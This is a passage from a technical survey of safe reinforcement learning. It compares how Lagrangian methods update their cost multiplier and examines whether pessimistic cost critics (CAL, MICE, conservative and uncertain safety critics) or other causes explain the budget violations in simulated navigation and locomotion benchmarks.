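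Updating lambda from measured costs doesn't help when the budget can't be met. Keswani and colleagues also trained agents to drive in simulated random traffic with a budget of 0.1 per episode, and every method, including theirs, ended above it. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. Even accurate measurements keep raising lambda throughout training if they stay above the budget.

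Tetteh and Fleming tried nearly the same design, with a 32-quantile cost critic for the actor and a multiplier that tracked the measured cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every setting they tried, while the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 200 to 420. Their version with an ordinary cost critic, described earlier, did no better. Each setting had a single seed, and their test is stricter than a limit on the mean cost, but basing the multiplier on measured costs was not enough for those tasks.

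Another combination would use both signals in one controller, with the critic's excess in the proportional term and the measured excess in the integral term:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;K_P\left(\hat J_c-d_\gamma\right)+K_I\sum_k\left(\bar C_k-d\right)\right)$$

Here d_γ is the budget on the critic's discounted scale and C̄_k is the average measured cost at update k. The critic would provide the quick response through the proportional term. The integral term stops changing only when measured costs equal the budget, so it would offset the shift that a constant critic error causes in the proportional term. None of the algorithms above splits the signals this way. If the integral term can't go below zero, it can't compensate when the critic overestimates so much that the proportional term alone exceeds the ideal lambda.

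### Which signal do existing implementations use?

According to the Safe SLAC paper, the 2021 version of WCSAC updates the multiplier using the critic's predictions, averaged over replayed states. CAL, by Wu and colleagues, also uses its critics, but takes a deliberately high estimate from them. Safe SLAC, PID Lagrangian and SL-SAC use measured episode costs.

You can't tell from a method's name which signal its multiplier follows. SAC-Lag, for example, can use either. Wu and colleagues derive the method's weakness from a dual update that uses the critic's estimate, but a SAC-Lag column in a benchmark table may come from code that uses episode costs. The same uncertainty applies to results from shared libraries. Spoor and colleagues trained with OmniSafe, a widely used collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and write the update in terms of the policy's expected cost without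 saying how the program estimates it. Anyone who uses results from OmniSafe, FSRL or OpenAI's older Safety Starter Agents as evidence about critic bias should check which cost estimate the code passes to the multiplier, separately for on-policy and off-policy agents.

In on-policy training, measured episode costs are the fairly clear choice, because every update has fresh episodes, so the measurements have little delay and the critic's speed adds nothing. In off-policy training, measured costs are still the safer default for the integral part of the update, provided that lambda moves slowly enough for the noise or has some proportional damping. The critic is the better choice where episodes are missing or badly out of date, as in semi-batch training, but the designer then needs another way to check the overall level of its estimates.

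| Dual signal | Bias | Variance | Delay | Likely direction of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's average over replayed states (WCSAC) | The critic's own, usually downwards, plus any mismatch in units | Low between batches, but errors last for many updates | Short, except after rare costs | Lasting violation |
| Deliberately high critic estimate (CAL) | Upwards where the critics disagree | Low between batches | Short, except after rare costs | Excess conservatism, or violation where all critics miss the same costs |
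| Mean of recent episode costs (Safe SLAC, PID Lagrangian) | None for the training policy, but the deployed policy may differ | High when a few episodes hold most of the cost | Close to nothing on-policy, several episodes off-policy | Oscillation and temporary violation, with some conservatism from the floor at zero |
| Worst share of recent episode costs (SL-SAC) | Above the mean by design | Often higher than for the mean | The same as for the mean | Excess conservatism against a mean budget, or lambda rising without limit if the tail can't meet it |

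## Do corrections for underestimation make policies too cautious?

The usual remedy for a critic that underestimates cost is to raise its estimates. If the increase is larger than the error, the dual update keeps the true cost below the budget, and the policy earns less reward than the budget allows. An agent can gain at most the ideal multiplier in reward for each unit added to the budget, and it loses at least that much for each unit removed. If that multiplier is 2, an unneeded margin of 5 reduces reward by at least 10. The loss can be much larger on a task like PointCircle1, where reward drops steeply at low cost.

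### Early pessimistic critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In their set-up the cost is 1 in a failure state, which ends the episode, and 0 elsewhere, so the budget is a limit on the probability of failure. The critic minimises the ordinary TD error plus an extra term:

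$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q_c(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\hat Q_c(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where D is the replay buffer. The term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the buffer. For a critic that stores its values in a table, setting the derivative to zero shows that the term shifts each training target by

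$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where π_D is the frequency of the action in the buffer. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the buffer contains them equally often. The target rises by 0.6α for the first action and falls by 0.6α for the second, which is an average rise of 0.36α over the policy's own choices. TD learning then passes the rise back through earlier states. At a gamma of 0.99, the overestimate grows to about 36α if the other states are similar, so even an α of 0.01 adds 0.36 to a number that is supposed to be a probability. The push disappears when the policy matches the buffer. It responds to how unfamiliar the policy's actions are, and not to the size of the critic's error.

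During data collection, the agent also uses the critic in each state to pick the action with the lowest estimated cost from up to 100 drawn from its policy. This brings back the minimisation bias more strongly than before, because the lowest of 100 independent estimates lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value. The pessimistic term has to outweigh this bias as well.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability after each policy update. It is CPO's bound plus a sampling error, minus Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the average overestimate of the cost advantage. Overestimation therefore acts as a margin on the budget. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. As with CPO, the remaining term is usually too large for the bound to guarantee much. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration methods in five simulated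 navigation, manipulation and locomotion domains.

WCSAC (2021) constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes, which it estimates by learning both the mean and the variance of the cost return. For a normal distribution, the worst tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, with independent costs and a converted budget of 2.5, even a perfect critic would lead to a mean episode cost near 12, less than half the budget of 25. That is correct if the goal is to limit the worst outcomes, but anyone who only wants the mean under 25 loses reward. More data would not shrink the gap, because it comes from chance variation between episodes, not from error in the critic.

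### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

CAL, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2024, instead adds a margin for what the critic has not yet learned. With E cost critics, its UCB estimate is

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\hat Q_c^{i}(s,a)+k\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\hat Q_c^{i}(s,a)-\bar Q_c(s,a)\right)^2}$$

where Q̄_c is the mean of the critics and k sets the size of the margin. If this estimate is never below the true cost, every policy that passes the check on the estimate also meets the real constraint, but some policies that meet the real constraint fail the check. Suppose the mean is right, the converted budget is 2.5 and the critics disagree by 0.6. With k = 0.5 the margin is 0.3, and the episode cost settles at about 22. With k = 2 the margin is 1.2 and the cost settles at about 13.

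Each critic trains on its own prediction for the next state, so the margin never enters a training target, which keeps it from growing. If every target included a margin of 0.3, TD learning would multiply it by up to 99 at a gamma of 0.99.

The other half of the method is a quadratic penalty. With Ĵ_c for the UCB estimate averaged over states, the actor maximises

$$\hat J_r-\lambda\left(\hat J_c-d\right)-\frac{c}{2}\left(\hat J_c-d\right)^2$$

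as long as λ/c is larger than d − Ĵ_c, and otherwise maximises reward alone. The constant c acts as the proportional gain described in the previous section, and it also limits caution. With λ = 1 and c = 10, the cost term drops out as soon as the estimate is 0.1 under the budget, whereas a plain dual update would need many steps to bring lambda down.

Wu and colleagues expect the penalty to shrink the margin indirectly, by steadying the policy. A steadier policy stays near one solution, so the new data cover the states around it. The critics' estimates then differ less in those states, and the policy can move towards the true budget. Wu and colleagues prove, in a continuous-time model, that the updates of the policy and of lambda slow down near a local optimum if c is large enough. On Hopper and PointButton2, the disagreement between critics did fall towards zero. Disagreement usually falls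 with more training, so these curves are consistent with the explanation but don't show that the penalty caused the fall.

The ablations show the price of each part:

- With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and the algorithm never reached a safe policy on PointButton2 and CarButton1. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also held back the reward.
- With c = 0, performance oscillated so badly that both reward and constraint satisfaction suffered. Raising c reduced the oscillations but slowed the growth of reward, and a very large c made it much slower.

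A critic ensemble averages out some noise even with no margin (k = 0), so the failure at that setting means averaging was not enough on those two tasks.

CAL's final settings use little pessimism, with k set to 0.5 on every task except PointPush1, where it is 0.8. CAL uses four cost critics on the velocity tasks and six on the navigation tasks. The penalty constant is 10 for most tasks, 100 for Ant, and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid. CAL makes 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid, and 40 on HalfCheetah. With six cost critics, a run of a million steps at 20 updates per step needs 120 million cost-critic updates.

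With these settings, CAL does not look too cautious. Wu and colleagues compared it with five on-policy methods that had five million steps each. CAL's reward was comparable to the best of them on each task, although IPO got higher reward on several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the constraint on every task.

Their semi-batch test of automated bidding covered 204.8 million records from 47,244 advertisers on a real platform over four weeks, with one policy update per week. The goal was to maximise what advertisers pay while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment.

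| Method | Week 3: payments | Week 3: violation rate | Week 4: payments | Week 4: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| SAC with PID control | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

Payments are on a normalised scale. CAL earned the most and broke the constraint least, so even with its margin it did no worse than the alternatives. But it still missed the target for about one advertiser in six, and the test did not include a version of CAL with k = 0.

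### Does disagreement between critics measure their error?

CAL relies on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong, but they can agree on a wrong value, as in the earlier example with sparse costs.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly the critics' errors correlate. Suppose each of six critics has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the chance that the UCB estimate is at or above the true cost.

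| Correlation between the errors of any two critics | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 79% |

With no margin, the chance is 50%, and at a correlation of 0.8, a k of 0.5 barely improves on that. CAL's critics differ only in their initial weights, so a high correlation is plausible. Gao and colleagues suspected the same of their own pair of critics.

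The table is also optimistic because it assumes the critics' errors average zero. When the critics share the same starting point, lag or missing costs, they underestimate cost together and the margin stays small. This probably happened early in training on PointButton2.

Adding critics does not fix an error they all share, but it does enlarge the margin slightly, because the standard deviation of a small sample tends to be too low. With independent errors, it averages 0.80 of the true value for four critics and 0.87 for six. Wu and colleagues found that larger ensembles generally lowered the cost, and some of that reduction may come from the larger margin rather than a better measure of error.

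Theoretical work on small problems uses visit counts instead. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with a finite number of states and actions. It adds to each action's estimated cost a bonus that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. Visit counts identify unseen states directly, whereas two critics can agree on a state that neither has seen. The bonus guarantees, with high probability, that no policy used during learning exceeds the budget in expected cost.

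The guarantee requires the agent to start with a policy that it already knows to be safe, and it costs a lot of reward. One part of the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{N}}$$

where H is the episode length, S and A the numbers of states and actions, K the number of episodes, δ the allowed chance of failure and N the number of visits. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and a δ of 0.01, this part is 0.46 per step after 100 visits, for costs between 0 and 1. It is still 0.05 after 10,000 visits. Another part, which covers uncertainty about where actions lead, comes on top.

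Yu and colleagues note that too large a bonus prevents the agent from getting a high reward. They propose a smaller bonus that still keeps the guarantee. It lowers the bound on lost reward by a factor of the square root of the episode length, or about 32 for 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. The bound is also inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the cost of the initial safe policy. With a budget of 25, it is five times as large for an initial policy with a cost of 24 as for one with a cost of 20.

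### An extra cost near remembered hazards

MICE, the 2025 method of Gao and colleagues, raises the cost itself near places where the agent has been unsafe. It stores states that incurred a cost in a memory, after compressing each one with a random projection. For a new state it finds the ten nearest entries and computes an intrinsic cost:

$$c^{I}=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_j^{2}+\xi}}$$

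where ℓ_j is the distance to entry j and ξ is 0.001. If all ten entries lie at the same distance, the result is 3.2 at distance 0, 0.95 at distance 0.1 and 0.10 at distance 1, before normalisation. The memory holds only samples from the previous policy, and a trust region keeps the new policy close to that one, so the stored hazards are ones that the policy might still reach.

The critic's target becomes the sum of the ordinary cost, β times the intrinsic cost, and the discounted next prediction. Unlike CAL's margin, the weighted intrinsic cost is part of the target, so it accumulates over later states. If it averages 0.01 per step, it adds about 1 to the discounted cost return. In the running example, if the dual signal also includes it, the policy would settle at an episode cost of about 15 instead of 25.

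In MICE's version of PID Lagrangian, the correction reaches the signal that updates the multiplier, because the excess cost includes the corrected advantages. Gao and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the updated policy's cost that equals CPO's bound minus the total discounted intrinsic cost. The 2020 bound for conservative safety critics has the same form, and in both cases the correction acts as a margin on the cost budget.

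To prevent the margin from staying too large, MICE compares the critic with measured discounted costs from the current policy's episodes and adjusts β:

$$\beta'=\max\left\{\gamma^{n}\left(\beta_n-\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^{I}}\right),\,0\right\}$$

Here ε_n is the critic's estimate minus the measured value, α is the critic's step size and n is the number of the update. Underestimation makes ε_n negative, which raises β, and overestimation lowers β. This correction responds to the critic's actual error, which the ensemble's disagreement does not measure.

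The factor γ^n makes the intrinsic cost fade whatever the error is. If n counts every adjustment and the critic is accurate, less than 1% of the initial β remains after 30 adjustments at γ = 0.99. By the 500th adjustment, the response to a new error is below 1% of its original strength. Taken literally, the formula can correct only errors that appear early in training.

The convergence proof works because the added cost fades. Gao and colleagues show that the critic converges to the correct values if the task has finitely many states and actions, the values are stored in a table and the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often. An ordinary cost critic also converges under such conditions. The theorem therefore shows that the added cost doesn't permanently distort the critic's values in that setting, but it doesn't cover neural networks or the tasks in the experiments.

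Those tasks were four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with the same six seeds and ten million steps as the bias measurements. MICE's critic estimates were close to the measured values, and its policies violated the constraint far less often during training than those of PID Lagrangian and CUP, with similar or higher reward in most cases. On HalfCheetah, PID Lagrangian got more reward than MICE but exceeded the constraint limit. Gao and colleagues report that MICE had no violations during training on the running tasks. Saute and Simmer, two methods that aim for zero violations, also had none, but they got less reward than MICE. The results are reported as learning curves, so the differences are hard to quantify.

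In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced MICE's intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, which tests whether a simple margin would have been enough. All three constants lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. They conclude that MICE's gains come from information about where the hazards are, not merely from added caution.

The odd ordering may come from where the constants are added. The paper describes them as additions to the cost value function. A constant added to the critic's output appears in both value predictions in the advantage, c + γV(s′) − V(s), and lowers every advantage by (1 − γ) times the constant. MICE's dual signal divides the average advantage by 1 − γ, so the signal would fall by the full constant. The supposedly more pessimistic critic would then loosen the constraint, and 5 would loosen it more than 3. If the constants are instead added to the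 cost of each step, 3 becomes 300 after discounting, and no policy could meet a budget of 25. Either way, the ablation does not test a moderate margin on the budget.

### Does pessimism flatten the cost landscape?

Bethell and colleagues argue that conservative safety critics, by biasing all costs upwards, inflate or flatten the cost landscape, so the actor receives weak gradients and stops improving. This objection is different from the concern about excess margin.

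Adding the same amount to every cost estimate doesn't flatten the critic, because the differences between actions stay the same. Flattening requires a correction that varies across actions or a ceiling on the estimates. Suppose two actions have true failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the critic can't output more than 1. Adding 0.5 gives 0.7 and 1, which narrows the difference from 0.4 to 0.3. Adding 0.8 gives 1 for both, so the estimates no longer distinguish them. If the flattening is mild and even, an accurate dual signal would raise lambda until the cost affects the actor strongly enough again, but no value of lambda helps where the slope is zero.

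Their Uncertain Safety Critic (2026) applies the conservative term more selectively. It scores each stored transition by how poorly the rest of the batch determines the critic's output there. The weight on the conservative term is the logarithm of one plus this score, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each critic update, the algorithm also picks the most uncertain transitions and trains the critic towards values interpolated from nearby transitions with more certain predictions.

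Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign of the conservative term against the released code. As printed, the loss lowers the estimates for randomly drawn actions and raises the estimate for the stored action. That is the usual direction for rewards, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed it to make their cost critic pessimistic.

The results on six tasks appear below. The value χ given for each task is its cost limit, in the notation of the 2020 work.

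| Task | Limit | Standard critic: reward | Cost | Conservative critic: reward | Cost | Uncertain critic: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.60 | 1.02 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 7.54 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.12 | 5.96 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 2.48 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 1.98 | 3.18 | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
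| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 | 0.32 | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

The uncertain critic earned the most reward of the three on four tasks. The table gives less support to the complaint about uniform pessimism, since the conservative critic earned more than the standard one on four of the six tasks. It also exceeded the cost limit on five, so its policies were not too cautious in the sense of staying needlessly far below that limit. The uncertain critic exceeded the limit on four tasks, by a wide margin on CarButton1 and CarButton2. Many of these differences are smaller than the spread of the results.

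Bethell and colleagues summarise the gain as about 40% fewer safety violations. They describe a reduction of nearly that size on CarButton1, where the cost was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no constraint, but the standard safety critic had a cost of 5.96 on the same task.

The evidence for flattening comes from the cost maps described earlier, where the squared error of the slope was 1.95 for the conservative critic, more than three times that of the standard critic. A completely flat map would have an error equal to the mean square of the true slope. That value is not reported, so the error shows only that the conservative critic's slopes were wrong. They could have been too steep or misplaced instead of too flat. The same critic separated safe from unsafe areas best, with a contrast error of 0.04, against 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two critics.

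### Pessimism with a fixed data set

In offline learning the agent can't visit the states it is unsure about, so a margin for uncertainty may never shrink. Guo and colleagues combine two corrections. They subtract a multiple of the estimated cost of the policy's own actions from the critic's loss, which raises those estimates, and then apply the UCB formula to an ensemble. The main form of their algorithm has no multiplier. It improves the reward if the UCB estimate is clearly below the budget, reduces the cost if the estimate is clearly above, and combines the two gradients in between. They acknowledge that this narrows the set of feasible policies.

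On four speed-limited running tasks with a cost budget of 10, Guo and colleagues' policies used 89%, 0%, 79% and 30% of the budget. On HalfCheetah, where their policy used none of the budget, a policy that imitated the data earned a normalised reward of 0.98, against 0.86 for theirs. But the imitating policy's cost was 19 times the budget, so it is unclear how much reward the best policy within the budget could have earned. In the same comparison, CPQ, an earlier method that gives unfamiliar actions a high cost, was so pessimistic that it incurred no cost on the Ant task but had a normalised reward of −1.01, against 0.88 for Guo and colleagues' method.

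### When a fixed margin would do as well

The dual update averages the UCB estimate into a single number and compares it with the budget d. This is the same as comparing the critics' mean with d minus k times their average disagreement. If the right margin stayed constant during training, a designer could get the same effect by lowering the budget, without training an ensemble.

Corrections for underestimation usually don't make policies too cautious, but a fixed margin can. Suppose the critic underestimates by 1.0 early in training and by 0.1 at the end, on the scale of the converted budget of 2.5. A fixed margin of 1.0 keeps the early policies on budget but holds the final one at an episode cost of 16. With a fixed margin of 0.1, the final policy uses the whole episode budget of 25, but the early ones settle near 34. If lambda is 2 per unit of episode cost, the larger margin lowers the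 final policy's reward by at least 18 units. An adaptive margin avoids both problems if it shrinks along with the error. If the critics' estimates agree early on only because their training data contains no costs yet, a large fixed margin is safer.

A fixed margin is reasonable when the critic's error is roughly steady, or when only the final policy matters and the designer can test for the error at the end. It is also easier to set than k, because the designer can measure the error by running the policy, while k has no direct meaning in cost units.

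A margin on the budget can't help the actor choose between actions, because it is the same for every action. The UCB estimate adds k times the slope of the disagreement to the actor's gradient, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions. This helps if the underestimated actions are the unfamiliar ones, but it loses reward if an unfamiliar action is safe and earns more. CAL's ablation changes k in both the actor and the dual update. Using k in only one of them would show how much of the gain could have come from a lower budget.

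The dual update needs no margin when it uses measured episode costs, though a pessimistic critic could still help the actor or limit violations before lambda has risen far enough. In semi-batch training, where measurements arrive rarely, a designer could combine the approaches. After each collection period, they would compare the critic's predictions with the measured discounted costs and, until the next period, lower the working budget by the amount the predictions fell short.

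## How much of the violation seen in benchmarks comes from the cost critic?

Policies trained under a cost budget often exceed it in testing. A cost critic that underestimates costs could cause this, but so could several other faults, and results tables rarely contain enough information to tell these causes apart.

### Testing the final policies

Tetteh and Fleming (October 2026) ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes with a budget of 25. They used the policy's mean action instead of a random draw, and rearranged the hazards for each episode. The table gives their results on PointGoal1, where a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among eight hazards. FOCOPS is an on-policy method from 2020 that also uses a Lagrange multiplier. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

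| Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst tenth of episodes | Mean cost, other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |

The first four algorithms exceeded the budget in ordinary episodes as well as in their worst ones. CPO met the budget on average, but it earned almost no reward and its worst episodes still had very high costs. With three or four runs per row, differences as small as 47 versus 48 are not meaningful. On two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, mean costs ranged from 51 to 87, and some of those rows come from only one or two runs.

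Tetteh and Fleming's tail-driven multipliers, described earlier, did not fix the violations. The multipliers used a window of ten training episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode. Tetteh and Fleming compared 17 configurations on PointGoal1, including other kinds of constraint and one agent with no constraint, and none brought the worst tenth within the budget. As the penalty grew, return collapsed, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose.

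### Why the numbers don't convict the critic

Tetteh and Fleming took their main SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian baselines from OmniSafe. OmniSafe's published PPO-Lagrangian code updates lambda with the measured episode cost and uses the cost critic only in the policy update. Its SAC-Lagrangian code does the same after a warm-up period. Underestimation by the critic therefore can't have lowered lambda directly in these runs, unless they used a different version of the code. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the SafePO library, also describes an update based on the cost of current episodes.

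This rules out the failure that Wu and colleagues derived for SAC-Lagrangian, in which an underestimate of cost keeps lambda low. The critic could still have caused violations through the actor path. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure the critic's error, but the first three rows are weak evidence against this explanation. SAC-Lagrangian trains its critic on replayed data and the other two algorithms train theirs on fresh data, so their critics should make different errors, yet all three reached nearly the same return and cost. One would expect such similar results if lambda had hardly affected any of them yet.

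A comparison with the results of Spoor and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25, but for 35 million steps instead of one million, and averaged the results over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Tetteh and Fleming: return | Mean cost | Spoor and colleagues: return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
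| PointButton1 | 7.0 | 71 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| PointPush1 | 0.6 | 49 | 4.4 | 25.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,146 | 548 | 2,746 | 22.3 |
| Hopper | 517 | 7.5 | 1,683 | 24.5 |
| Walker2d | 551 | 52 | 3,128 | 22.6 |
| Ant | 171 | 4.1 | 3,387 | 27.8 |

In the longer runs, every mean cost is within 3 of the budget. An accurate dual signal should bring the cost there regardless of any scale error in the actor's critic. The two studies differ in more than training length. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients, started lambda at 1 and measured cost on training episodes. More training also gives the critic more data. Still, a biased dual signal isn't needed to explain why an algorithm exceeds the budget by a factor of 22 on HalfCheetah in one study and meets it in another.

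### The rival causes and what each predicts

If lambda moves too slowly, it should still be rising when training stops, the measured training cost should be above the budget, and longer training should remove the violation. Lambda could plausibly move too slowly in PPO-Lagrangian. With 20,000 steps between updates, a common setting for navigation tasks, a million-step run updates lambda only 50 times. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps each step close to the learning rate however large the excess cost is. At a learning rate of 0.035, lambda could therefore rise by only about 1.75 in that run, compared with about 61 over 35 million steps.

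The right step size for updating lambda also varies between tasks. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, divided the excess cost by the budget before each update, but still needed step sizes from 0.002 on Hopper to 0.12 on Humanoid. They update lambda only when an episode finishes, so they used 0.1 on a swimming robot, whose episodes never end early and therefore allow fewer updates. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial lambda or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

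If the violations come from oscillation instead, the average cost over a long stretch of training should be near the budget, but the final policy may be anywhere in the cycle. Some seeds would end over budget and others under it, and neighbouring checkpoints from one run would have different costs. *Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. It trained controllers that choose how long to wait before their next control update, with a Lagrange multiplier on safety violations. On a simulated pendulum, the violation rate was 7.95% at the best checkpoint and 43.49% for the final model, with a spread of 48.55 points. That is nearly the largest spread possible around such a mean, so the outcomes must have split between almost constant violation and almost none. On a simulated quadrotor, the rate was 35.40% at the best checkpoint and 59.35% for the final model.

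Tetteh and Fleming tested only final policies, so their results can't distinguish oscillation from a steady violation. Spoor and colleagues averaged over 1.75 million steps, longer than one of Tetteh and Fleming's entire runs. That average would hide oscillation, whereas a single snapshot exaggerates it.

If the violation comes from switching from random actions in training to mean actions in testing, the training cost should match the budget while the test cost doesn't. Testing the same policy with random actions should then close the gap. Simsir and colleagues plotted both costs for their policies and report that the two can differ appreciably.

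Some of the violation may also come from the task itself, if few policies are both safe and rewarding. In that case, return should fall as cost falls, whichever critic or multiplier the algorithm uses. Tetteh and Fleming think this could explain violations in navigation tasks, where hazards may lie in states the robot has to pass through. To examine this, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using their own algorithm with a fixed lambda and one seed.

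| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Mean cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

With the standard eight hazards, the episodes within budget got as much reward as the others but made up only a third of all episodes. The robot probably met the budget when the hazards happened to be off its direct path. The run with two hazards failed to learn the task at all, which shows that a single seed is weak evidence.

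Overlap doesn't explain the mean costs on PointGoal1. Spoor and colleagues' best fixed multiplier there reached a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. The policies in the first table had returns of about 25.5 at a cost near 50, so halving the cost would have reduced the return by only about 7%. Overlap is a better explanation on PointButton1, where FOCOPS had a return of 11.1 at a cost of 86 and Spoor and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 5.6 at a cost of 26.7.

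Overlap also can't explain why the worst episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's runs still had high cost after return had collapsed. A robot that starts outside the hazards and stands still incurs no cost, so a heavy enough penalty should at least lead to a safe policy, even if it earns no reward. Something must have kept the actor from finding that policy, and an inaccurate cost critic is one possible cause.

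### What fixed multipliers reveal

A run with a fixed lambda has no dual update, so any violation comes from the choice of lambda, the actor path or the task. This makes fixed runs a useful baseline. Spoor and colleagues swept fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and, for each budget, picked the value at which the smoothed cost curve crossed it. They then retrained with that value and compared the result with automatic updates.

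On PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, the chosen fixed multiplier was 2.31. It gave a return of 23.8 and a cost of 25.5, almost the same as the plain dual update's 22.8 and 25.5, so the dual update added little error on this task. PID control got a return of 24.7 but exceeded the budget, with a cost of 30.8. On PointCircle1 the fixed multiplier had a higher return than the plain update (45.2 against 41.8) and a much lower cost (4.8 against 19.9). The plain update's return also varied far more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.3 against 1.1. Both versions train the same kind of cost critic, so the plain update's worse results on PointCircle1 must come mostly from the moving multiplier.

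The fixed runs were not always better. On Ant with a budget of 25, the fixed lambda gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, compared with an average return of 3,387 under the plain update. On Walker2d with a budget of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds was 319 under a fixed lambda and 59 under the plain update. Runs with the same lambda can thus reach very different costs because of what happens in the actor path, including errors in the critic. The dual update corrects much of this variation by giving each run its own lambda.

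Matching the fixed-multiplier runs doesn't rule out critic error, though, because those runs also learn from a cost critic. Their curve of return against cost shows the best trade-off that PPO reached with that critic. If the critic wrongly estimates which actions are safe, it lowers the whole curve, and a dual update can land exactly on the curve while the policy earns less than it could. In preliminary runs on PointCircle1, with 15 multiplier values and five seeds, SAC had a worse trade-off than PPO. Its critic may be part of the reason, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

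Smoothing is another source of uncertainty, and Spoor and colleagues blame it for the fixed-lambda run on PointCircle1, which had a cost of 4.8 when the target was 25. A fixed lambda can also miss the budget because of the curve's shape. On Hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. If that shape is real, a fixed lambda tends to push the policy to one end of the flat part, because some point beyond each end gives a better score than the middle. A policy can therefore miss a budget in that range even with a good critic.

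### Evidence that the actor's critic matters

*SafeDreamer* (2023), which plans with a learned model of the environment, attributes the poor results of model-free Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to inaccurate critics. It updates its own multiplier from measured episode costs, so its planner is meant to offset only the critic errors that affect the choice of actions.

Simsir and colleagues saw a failure of this kind while preparing their SAC-Lagrangian baseline. The multiplier followed measured episode costs, but the cost critic's output fell to about −800, although the true value must lie between 0 and 100, and the agent's return collapsed. They explain that the actor minimises lambda times the critic's output, which has no lower limit. At a lambda of 1, a predicted cost of −800 outweighs almost any reward on a navigation task, so the actor pursues cost reductions that aren't real.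 Stopping the critic from predicting less than zero was enough to prevent the divergence.

They also came closer than the other studies to isolating the actor path. In their own method, a neural network predicts how soon the next cost will occur, and the algorithm subtracts lambda times this prediction from the reward and updates lambda from measured costs. They replaced the predictor with an ordinary discounted cost critic, adjusted the penalty to keep its average size the same, and left the other settings unchanged. On CarGoal1, the ordinary critic led to a lower return and more violations. On PointCircle1, returns were similar but violations were higher late in training. So even when lambda is updated from the same signal, changing the prediction used to penalize the policy can change the violation. The comparison doesn't show that the ordinary critic was inaccurate, because even a perfect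 cost critic predicts something different from the time to the next cost.

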